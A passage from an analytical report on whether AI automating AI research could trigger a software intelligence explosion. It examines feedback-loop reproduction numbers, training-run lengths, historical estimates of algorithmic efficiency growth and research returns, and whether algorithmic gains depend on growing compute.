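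The delay doesn't affect whether the reproduction number exceeds 1, but it limits how fast the loop can amplify a small lead. However much research a developer does, the lead can grow by at most a factor of that number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month delay, a developer whose efficiency is 1% higher than it would otherwise have been could be at most 1.44% ahead a year later. With a one-month delay, the lead could reach about 9%.

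This cap limits how fast small differences grow, not progress as a whole, so a very large jump can still happen within one long cycle. In one of his simulations, Burtsev marks one level of capability as artificial general intelligence and another as superintelligence, and sets the delay at half a year throughout. Without recursive gain, going from the first level to the second takes 72 years. With weak gain that never brings the reproduction number above 1, it takes 53 years, and with the strongest gain he tries, it takes a little over five months. That is less than the delay, so all the feedback during the transition comes from capabilities the systems had before it began.

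Burtsev chose the gains and levels to illustrate different outcomes, and he describes the half-year delay only as plausible. The simulations show which outcomes the equations allow but don't estimate how likely each one is. In every simulation the frontier has a fixed limit, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 unless a new research paradigm moves the limit.

He also extends the model to several developers who learn from one another. If two developers each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7 and gain a further 0.4 from the other's discoveries, neither could sustain the loop alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. This makes Hanson's point about dependence on outside innovations less reassuring, because innovations that spread between developers can keep a loop going across a whole industry.

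### How short can a round get?

In Ord's examples, a round takes anywhere from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Training a new model from scratch lies in between and is the best-known obstacle to rapid rounds.

Tom Davidson put the typical training run for a leading model at about three months in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he labelled a rough research note. He argued that retraining won't block acceleration. Suppose that, without retraining, algorithmic efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. (In the worked example with r at 1.2, it has to double ten times.) With retraining, developers must also halve the length of training runs to double the pace. They can do this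 by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, rather than a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extremely fast loop, where the pace would otherwise double with each doubling of efficiency, the requirement rises from one doubling to two.

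Forethought's simulations give a much longer delay. They start when AI has just taken over the research and efficiency is doubling roughly once a month, about ten times as fast as Davidson estimated for 2025. The version with retraining splits the compute equally between research and training. This table gives the number of months until efficiency goes to infinity.

| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run lasts 100 days | First run lasts 30 days |
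|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining roughly triples the explosion's duration if training runs start at 100 days and doubles it if they start at 30. The 20% figure is lower because it assumes that developers gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over the research completely. If AI took over suddenly, the runs would still be long. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs become much shorter beforehand or upgrades to existing models bring large gains.

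Neither calculation includes a minimum training time. The table lists dates on which efficiency becomes infinite, which Ord's theorem rules out if every round takes at least some fixed time, even a second. The simulation avoids the problem by treating training as continuous, adding new training to what the model already has. It therefore describes continual upgrading better than retraining from scratch. Davidson has shown that retraining need not stop acceleration if training runs can keep getting shorter, but has not shown that they can.

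How much this limit matters depends on how short a useful run can be. If each halving of the run takes six doublings of efficiency, a 90-day run falls to a month after nine or ten doublings, a gain of roughly 700-fold, and to 11 days after eighteen doublings, a gain of about 260,000-fold. The limit would therefore matter fairly early in an explosion if useful runs must last at least a month, but AI could improve enormously before reaching it if they can be as short as a week or two.

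Developers would have a strong incentive to shorten their runs. A run normally uses the algorithms available when it starts, so a long one may fall behind a run that starts later with better ones. If the number of chips is fixed and algorithms improve steadily, the run that achieves the most by a given deadline lasts 1.44 times as long as efficiency takes to double. If efficiency doubles every month, that is about six weeks, so a 100-day run looks unnecessarily long.

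The research group Epoch AI found in 2024 that training times for notable models had grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, and in 2025 it predicted that leading runs would probably stop lengthening by around 2027. This trend is weak evidence about how short a useful run can be, because longer runs got more training out of the same chips and developers had little reason to look for the minimum.

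Reducing the compute used in training doesn't always reduce the time proportionally. Training changes a network in steps, each starting from the result of the last. A method that needs fewer steps shortens the run, but one that uses less compute per step may not if the chips spend much of the time exchanging data. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) similarly argues that more compute lets researchers run more experiments in parallel, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens a chain of computations that have to happen in order.

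Trammell adds that only so many researchers can divide up the work and use one another's results at any moment, and that raising this number is itself a research task. If methods for working in parallel improve as quickly as the workforce grows, the usual models hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, or full automation raises the growth rate only once. That last outcome resembles Ord's third phase, but the cause is a limit on useful labour rather than a fixed round length.

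Upgrades to existing models avoid full training runs. Developers can fine-tune a model (train it a little further on selected examples), give it better tools and instructions, or store its numbers with fewer digits so that it needs less hardware to run. Such rounds could take days or less. Ord expects the shortest of them to run out of gains quickly. A model that repeatedly redesigns the software around itself may improve for a while, but he thinks this is very unlikely to go far if the model itself never changes. His reasoning is plausible, though he doesn't estimate how far such upgrades could go.

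A bottleneck that lengthens every round by the same percentage limits acceleration much less than a minimum time per round does. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the difficulty of producing training data better than anything humans can supply might make every round take 50% longer, but each round would still be shorter than the one before. Rounds of 12, 6, 3 months and so on would become 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, and the whole series would finish within three years instead of two. If the bottleneck instead added a month to each round, the rounds would take 13, 7, 4 months and so on, and none would ever take less than a month.

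Which of these is closer to the truth depends on engineering details that the theorem doesn't cover. Ord thinks a minimum round time is particularly likely but gives no figure for it. He suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for initial training and later training on problems with checkable answers. If those times stayed at a month or more while AI took over the research, that would be evidence of a minimum. If they fell to weeks and then days, the hyperexponential phase could last much longer.

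## Historical records: how fast algorithms improved and what research effort bought

Researchers estimate r, the returns to research, from historical data because the theory doesn't fix its value. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are hard to measure, and published estimates of efficiency growth alone range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

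### Counting what compute does not explain

The simplest way to infer algorithmic efficiency is to fix a level of performance and record how much compute or time developers need to reach it as methods improve, as OpenAI did for image recognition. More recently, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. A fixed threshold becomes less informative with age, however, because progress on a task that was hard in 2019 may be a poor guide to progress on the tasks that matter now.

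The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once. Anson Ho and colleagues did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many standard tests into one capability score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is built on the same method. They related the score to compute like this:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with the natural logarithm of compute, and b is a model's algorithmic quality, the part of its score that compute does not explain. The estimated value of k is 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching one year's gain with compute alone would require the logarithm of compute to rise by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which is about six times as much compute. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell about 6-fold a year.

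Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't account for. In both cases, any errors in measuring the inputs end up in the estimate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues warn that compute estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain. If outsiders estimated compute correctly at the start of a two-year period but underestimated it by half at the end, they would measure a real gain of 4.2-fold a year as 6-fold.

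The choice of method affects estimates even in a well-documented field. Using a fixed threshold, OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019. Forethought also cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 9 months for 2012 to 2022. Any speedup after 2019 is unlikely to explain such a large gap on its own.

### From 3-fold to 60-fold a year

The best-known estimate for language models comes from an earlier paper by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). It covers pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Using models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or fell about 3-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, about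 the same interval.

After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of good answers, reward it for solving problems and connect it to tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved results in a particular domain as much as five times the training compute would have. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of progress for the whole process, including pretraining: 3.5-fold a year from Parker Whitfill and others in 2025, and 10-fold a year from Ho in February 2026. Ho's figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article that gives his personal views. The two estimates cover the same process but differ almost threefold, so counting more of the process can't fully explain the higher figures.

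The highest estimates measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that some developer already has. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the published range at 3- to 60-fold a year. The upper end comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who estimated catch-up progress at 16- to 60-fold a year in December 2025. Frontier progress, by contrast, is what better algorithms add when a leading developer tries to reach a capability that nobody has yet.

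| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | whole process | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | models at the frontier of capability | 6-fold | 5 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | models at the frontier of algorithmic quality | 9-fold (3 to 40) | 4 months |
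| Ho, 2026 | whole process | 10-fold | 4 months |
| Scher, 2025 | catch-up progress | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

Over three years, an improvement of 3-fold a year compounds to 27-fold, 10-fold a year to 1,000-fold, and 60-fold a year to more than 200,000-fold.

Catch-up is easier because a latecomer can copy published methods, avoid experiments that failed elsewhere, and train a small model on a larger one's answers. Even so, the GPT-2 record, which also measures catch-up, shows only about a 2.5-fold improvement a year, perhaps because it covers only text prediction and leaves out the later training that raises modern test scores.

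Catch-up progress closely fits the definition of algorithmic efficiency, since it compares the compute needed for the same capability at two dates. But the stronger models that latecomers learn from exist partly because their developers had more compute, and training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. If the stock of chips stopped growing, a leading developer could still train one large model and use it to teach smaller ones, but it would have no better-equipped rival to learn from. The past 60-fold rate therefore probably overstates what fixed hardware would allow. The frontier figures are a safer guide, although growing compute may have contributed to those too.

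Several estimates cluster near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, lists the 8-month halving time alongside a figure of about 4-fold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and one of 3-fold from a study of AI prices. These estimates support one another less than they seem to, because Amodei was guessing and the price study measures the efficiency of running models, not of training them. The study took the falling prices of openly available models and removed the part due to cheaper hardware.

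Outside language models, the rates vary even more. Forethought lists doubling times of 4 to 6 months for machine translation, 4 months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota, though all of these figures come from rougher analyses over short periods. A survey of algorithms across computer science found that, on problems with very large datasets, nearly half of algorithm families barely improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. People study language models because the field advanced quickly, so its record is weak evidence of how often such progress stalls.

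*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which Katja Grace wrote for MIRI, was an early comparison of gains from better algorithms with gains from better hardware. It covered logic puzzles, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and planning problems, and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, and most came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years.

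The similar rates could mean that better hardware speeds up algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests that faster machines let researchers explore more complex ideas, some of which save compute. If so, progress would be harder with a fixed stock of chips. But the similar rates are weak evidence, because growing demand for computing would increase funding for research on both hardware and algorithms.

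### Dividing by research effort

If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's gives r. If efficiency doubles every 8 months while effort doubles every 12 months, r is 1.5. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and recommends it only for rough calculations.

One reason is that efficiency responds slowly when effort starts to grow faster. If the workforce in a field with a true r of 1 and a λ of 0.6 suddenly goes from doubling every two years to doubling every year, efficiency growth will eventually double too. But dividing efficiency growth by workforce growth over the first three years would give an estimated r of 0.65, or 0.55 if λ were 0.2. AI research has expanded quickly in recent years, so this bias may have lowered some estimates of r.

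The remedy is to estimate λ and β separately, from records detailed enough to show how efficiency responded to changes in effort. The equation has three unknown constants, so this takes at least four measurements of efficiency, or more if progress is noisy, and few fields have enough.

Computer chess is an exception. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, test proposed changes and estimate how much better each new version plays. Epoch AI converted each improvement into the extra computing time the old version would have needed to play as well, and used the number of tests to measure research effort. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away, so even the best data do not show whether r for chess is above or below it. The tests also use computing time, so the estimate reflects the combined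 returns to ideas and experiments, not the returns to labour alone.

Stockfish's efficiency also jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. Erdil and colleagues therefore built statistical models that allow for both sudden jumps and steady drift. They found that the estimates of λ, β and r change substantially with the assumed pattern of noise.

For the other fields in their study, they had only an average rate of efficiency growth and the number of people who published relevant papers. They started from a broad range of possible values for r and narrowed it using that single measurement. This table gives the central estimates.

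| Field | r | What became more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | computing time for the same strength of play |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | solving time |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | training compute |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | amount of practice needed |
| SAT solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | solving time |

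The 5th to 95th percentile range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. None of the four estimates above 1 is statistically distinguishable from 1, and Epoch AI puts more weight on chess because the chess data are better. Vision and reinforcement learning also don't quite fit the model of the loop, in which r concerns how efficiently AI researchers can be run.

The vision estimate also depends on which measurement of efficiency is used. Its r of 1.4 is based on efficiency doubling about every 9 months. With OpenAI's doubling time of 16 months and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 0.8. Two reasonable measurements can therefore put r on either side of 1, the threshold between accelerating and slowing progress.

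In 2025, Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models, using the number of published papers on language processing and deep learning. Their central estimate was higher than those for vision and reinforcement learning, but very uncertain.

Forethought also gives a much rougher estimate, an r of about 4, for algorithms in general. It is based on the median family of algorithms improving by 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Most programmers do not invent algorithms, though, and Forethought advises taking the estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

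From these estimates, Forethought's best guess is that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. This is higher than most values in the table because it allows up to a doubling for improvements made after pretraining, and up to another doubling for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. Both allowances are judgements, and counting the gains from later training would also require counting the people who worked on it. For a world with fixed compute, Forethought lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2, so progress could either accelerate or slow down.

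### Comparison with ordinary industries

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues studied industries from farming to semiconductors in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and concluded that research effort has to keep rising to hold growth steady. The figure on computer chips in the theory section comes from this paper.

One analysis of the American economy as a whole found an r of about 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues got 0.25 when they repeated it. At 0.32, doubling research effort raises productivity by only 25% in the long run. Doubling productivity takes almost nine times the effort at 0.32 and sixteen times at 0.25. If AI research had returns like these, a feedback loop of AI improving AI on a fixed set of chips would slow down quickly.

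Computer hardware is at the other extreme. Davidson estimated that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending in the long run, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Forethought says both estimates may be somewhat too high. Even so, a field can have an r well above 1 while needing ever more researchers to keep up its pace, as chip research does. Most estimates for software fall between those for the economy and those for chips, a range that includes the threshold of 1.

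Even the figure for the economy depends on how one measures output. Using official statistics, one study estimated that Chinese productivity grew by 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004. Another dataset implies growth close to zero, largely because it uses a higher estimate of China's output in 1978. Dividing these two rates by the same growth in research would give very different values of r.

Research effort can be even harder to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, but left it out because the decline drew on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not construct a series covering all of it. AI research has the same difficulty, since its results also depend on work done elsewhere.

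### Credit for people, or for chips

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill discuss this difficulty and criticise the existing estimates of r, including their own. Counting only papers about language leaves out research from other fields that language models use. For example, modern language models have "residual connections", which let information bypass layers of a network and drew heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out university researchers.

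They suggest that these omissions may make r look too low, but that flaws in the data could bias the estimates in either direction. A new field starts small and grows fast, while the wider research it draws on grows more slowly, so a broader count would show slower growth in effort for the same growth in efficiency. But nobody knows how much of that wider research to count. Adding all of computer vision would include a great deal of work that never helped language models, and ideas from outside may be less useful at the scale of the largest models.

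Another weakness is that the data on efficiency usually consist of one average growth rate. Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software had improved at a constant pace, although they suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. Such sparse data may not even show that effort matters. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort fits the record significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect. When efficiency and staff both rise smoothly, we can't tell from the record whether the added staff caused the progress or it would have happened anyway.

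The most serious problem for the loop is that compute grew alongside labour. Ho and Whitfill give the example of OpenAI, where staff grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025 and compute grew about 3.7-fold a year. They estimate that about two-thirds of research spending went on compute. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an extra dollar should bring as much progress whether it is spent on compute or staff. In that case, 1% more compute adds about 0.67% to research effort, and 1% more staff adds about 0.33%.

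In continuous growth rates (natural logarithms), compute grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and efficiency by 1.1. With weights of 0.67 on compute and 0.33 on staff, combined research effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives r = 1.1/1.15, just under 1. Dividing by staff growth alone would give 1.3, but that would credit staff with progress that came from compute.

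If compute stops growing and only labour multiplies, only a third of the effort grows, and the effective r falls to about 0.3. The first row of this table gives the result for their estimate that efficiency grows about 3-fold a year, and the other rows repeat the calculation for the higher estimates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if all credit goes to staff | r if staff and compute share the credit | Effective r with compute fixed |
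|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 6-fold | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 60-fold | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

How one assigns credit therefore matters about as much as the whole dispute over the speed of progress. In the last column, the loop stays above the threshold only at the highest estimate of catch-up progress, and that estimate is the least likely to hold without growing compute.

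The last column is pessimistic in assuming that better algorithms don't let researchers run more useful experiments on the same chips. Forethought points out that if a researcher could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. If each doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments the chips could run, all of the research effort would grow as algorithms improved, and the middle column would apply. Whether this happens depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size or need larger ones as models improve.

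The column is also optimistic because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing experiments, though less effectively. If each idea needs a minimum number of experiments, expanding the workforce eventually stops adding to progress.

Newer data on inputs do not resolve the ambiguity. Cunningham and colleagues, who also count chips as part of research effort, assume that effort and efficiency both grow 3-fold a year, which gives an r of 1. They acknowledge that compute for running AI researchers has recently grown much faster, which would make effort grow faster too. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at 4-fold a year and OpenAI's at 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is a poor measure of research effort, because it also covers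 serving customers and because the price of computing changes. But if research effort did grow 4-fold a year, efficiency would have to grow more than 4-fold a year for r to exceed 1.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical analysis of the same records will add little, and they propose controlled experiments instead. They would randomly assign compute budgets to research teams and compare how many improvements each team finds. If teams with little compute did nearly as well as teams with more, compute would account for less of the progress. They would also test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure how much of the past improvement came from better training data rather than better algorithms.

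The randomised trial was still only a proposal in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute, but noted that this would be expensive. As cheaper substitutes, they proposed using AI systems as the labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

In early tests at different model sizes, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that much of the measured progress in pretraining depended on growing compute (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). This adds to the doubt about crediting that progress to researchers.

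Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the matter. Testing a method at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford. And a trial with human teams would measure the value of extra compute only at roughly today's ratio of researchers to chips.

### Beyond the range of the data

The loop would soon move far from that ratio. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's compute per employee rose by nearly 60% a year. In a loop on fixed chips, hardware per AI researcher would instead halve with each doubling of efficiency. After ten doublings, a thousand times as many researchers would share the same chips.

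The jump at the start could be just as large. OpenAI's staff grew about 13-fold over those three years, whereas Forethought expects full automation to supply the equivalent of millions of top researchers, orders of magnitude more than the number of leading human researchers. Jones's equation was designed for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. The records do not show that λ, which captures how much researchers get in one another's way, stays the same when their number rises a thousandfold at once.

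The records are most useful for the first few doublings after AI takes over research, when AI researchers would still be working on similar problems to those people work on now, with similar methods. For that period, an r far below 1, like that of the American economy, looks unlikely as long as compute keeps growing with labour. If compute is fixed, estimates of r from the same records range from about 0.3 to 2. No published record covers a developer that multiplied its research workforce while keeping the same chips.

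## Experiments and spending data: do better algorithms need more compute?

Estimates of r for a fixed stock of chips differ widely, largely because researchers disagree about how much past progress to credit to compute. Compute may have contributed in two ways. Some methods save little compute in a small training run but a lot in a large one, so developers gain from them only as their runs grow. Researchers may also need many trial runs to find a good method, even one that works at any size. Either could slow a loop on fixed chips, because training runs would stop growing and AI researchers would have to share the existing hardware for experiments.

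### Retesting old methods at several sizes

Ho and colleagues' 2024 study estimated that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which methods produced this gain. They started with a small transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They then measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well.

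Most of these changes made less than a twofold difference, and the gains overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the design that transformers replaced, but the team found only a 7.9-fold difference when it compared the two directly. Including published estimates for improvements the team did not test, such as better training data, brings the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold.

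Methods whose benefits grow with scale could account for much of the difference. To check this, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). An LSTM reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier word directly. Some error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The rest falls as compute, C, rises:

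LSTM: avoidable error ∝ C^(−0.067)

transformer: avoidable error ∝ C^(−0.093)

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because the exponents of their fitted curves differ. According to those curves, an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to make fairly poor predictions and 29 times as much to make better ones. This ratio nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, and is about 77 at the compute levels of 2017, when transformers first appeared.

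By contrast, a transformer with four components changed back to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so those four improvements helped by roughly the same factor at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues also identified a change in how developers divide compute between larger networks and more training text. A formula published in 2020 favoured larger networks. With ten times the compute, a developer who followed it would make the network 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Research published in 2022 found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Following the 2020 formula wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

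This table gives the team's estimates for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for 2023.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | yes |
| Better balance between network size and text | 3.7-fold | yes |
| Other improvements included in the total | 2.6-fold | assumed not to |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally.

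The 88% is uncertain because the experiments used only around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in these checks. But the team found little earlier work on training large LSTMs, and better settings for them could narrow the gap with transformers.

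The share could also be too low. The team treated mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain is larger and grows with compute. The estimated gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

The study stops at 2023 and covers only pretraining. Forethought thinks later training on problems with checkable answers probably depends on scale too, since a model must sometimes succeed before developers can reward its successes. It concedes that there is no conclusive evidence.

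### Chicago's tests and the DeepSeek case

Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago had reached a similar conclusion with a cruder method. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI's newsletter, distinguished compute-independent advances, which help even in small models, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until models are large. The team looked at which models had adopted each advance and tested several of the advances on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

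Three compute-independent methods together gave about a 3.5-fold gain, while the team estimated that the transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain for large models. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. This is only a rough guess, because the team tested at a single size and relied on earlier publications to judge how the gains change with scale.

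One of his examples shows how researchers can miss a compute-dependent method. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a transformer needs. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models, which had enough memory anyway, so its value wasn't obvious. It became important once models grew.

Josephson's real-world example is DeepSeek-V3, a leading model from a Chinese company that had limited access to advanced chips because of export controls. The final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours, 11 times as many, on the more powerful H100s. DeepSeek reduced its chip time with better algorithms, including mixture-of-experts and using fewer digits for some calculations.

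DeepSeek's case shows that a developer with restricted hardware can make large efficiency gains, but it is weak evidence about whether a feedback loop could continue on a fixed number of chips. DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale, and its final run was still large, equivalent to 2,000 chips running for about eight weeks. It also used mixture-of-experts, on which other developers had published work years earlier. The 2.788 million chip-hours exclude the experiments before the final run.

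### If training runs stop growing

When the benefit of a method grows with scale, a developer can appear to make steady algorithmic progress without discovering anything. Suppose it trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the design. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of these models would rise by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but would stay at exactly twice that of ordinary transformers. If training runs stopped growing, the gains measured against LSTMs would stop too, until somebody found a better method.

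Past rates of progress therefore overstate what developers would have achieved with constant compute. Using an earlier version of the team's results, Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

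This correction can push r below the threshold for acceleration. With a doubling time of 13 months, efficiency grows about 1.9-fold a year. Dividing this growth rate by that of OpenAI's staff, as in the earlier historical calculation, gives an r of about 0.75 instead of 1.3. If compute also accounts for two-thirds of the contribution to research and then stops growing, the effective r falls from 0.3 to about 0.2. These figures are rough because the growth rates come from different periods and nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from one invention, the transformer. The average rate is therefore little help in predicting when the next such discovery will come.

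The evidence doesn't imply that algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing. If AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips found something as important as the transformer, they could immediately get its full advantage at that scale. They would miss only the further gains from applying it to larger training runs.

Forethought adds that larger runs may open up a new pool of possible improvements. The loop would start with far more compute than researchers have had for most of the field's history, so there could be many untried methods that work at that scale. On this view, scale dependence makes past progress a worse guide to the future, but progress could be either faster or slower than the past suggests. This is a reasonable argument for uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that the new pool is large.

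Cunningham and colleagues use a toy model to show how scale dependence could stop the loop. Forecasters usually assume that capability equals algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute, T. As an extreme alternative, the economists propose

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100. If A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability remains at 10,000, because the training runs are too small to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 200 would raise capability to 40,000, since the extra compute would also make more of those algorithms useful.

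In this model, AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms on fixed chips while capability stayed at T². The loop would stall because better algorithms would no longer produce better researchers. The problem looks milder in the transformer results, where tenfold more compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. In the toy model, it can increase the benefit from algorithms tenfold. The transformer results also give no evidence of a ceiling on what new methods could add at a given scale.

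The same economists offer another explanation for the findings. Developers expected their training runs to grow, so they looked for methods that work well in large runs. They had little reason to look for the best method at a fixed size, and they couldn't test methods that needed more compute than they had. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for better methods at a fixed size, as university groups already do to some extent.

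The GPT-2 record gives this explanation some support. GPT-2 was already a transformer, yet the time needed to train a model to its level fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that changes other than the transformer gave only about a tenfold gain by 2023, even at large scale. Researchers may therefore have made much more progress on modest training runs than those estimates suggest. Better training data, which the team left out of its total, and improvements since 2023 probably explain part of the difference. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so we can't tell from this record whether the same effort would bring similar gains at the frontier.

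### How far labour can replace experiments

A method that works at every size may still take many experiments to find. If more researchers can compensate for a lack of experiments, a growing AI workforce can keep speeding up progress with a fixed number of chips. If they can't, the number of experiments those chips can run will limit progress.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input replaces another. A common formula for research output, F, from experimental compute, E, and labour, L, is

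F = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The coefficients of ½ give compute and labour equal weight. If both start at 1, output is also 1. If labour then grows while compute stays fixed, and σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the labour term shrinks towards zero, so output approaches a maximum of (½)^(1/ρ). This maximum is 4 when σ is 2/3 (ρ = −1/2) and 32 when σ is 5/6 (ρ = −1/5). This table gives the increase in research output for different amounts of labour.

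| Increase in labour | σ = 2/3 | σ = 5/6 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 3.8-fold | 10-fold | 32-fold | 330-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 4.0-fold | 24-fold | 1,000-fold | about 320,000-fold |
| Unlimited | 4-fold | 32-fold | no limit | no limit |

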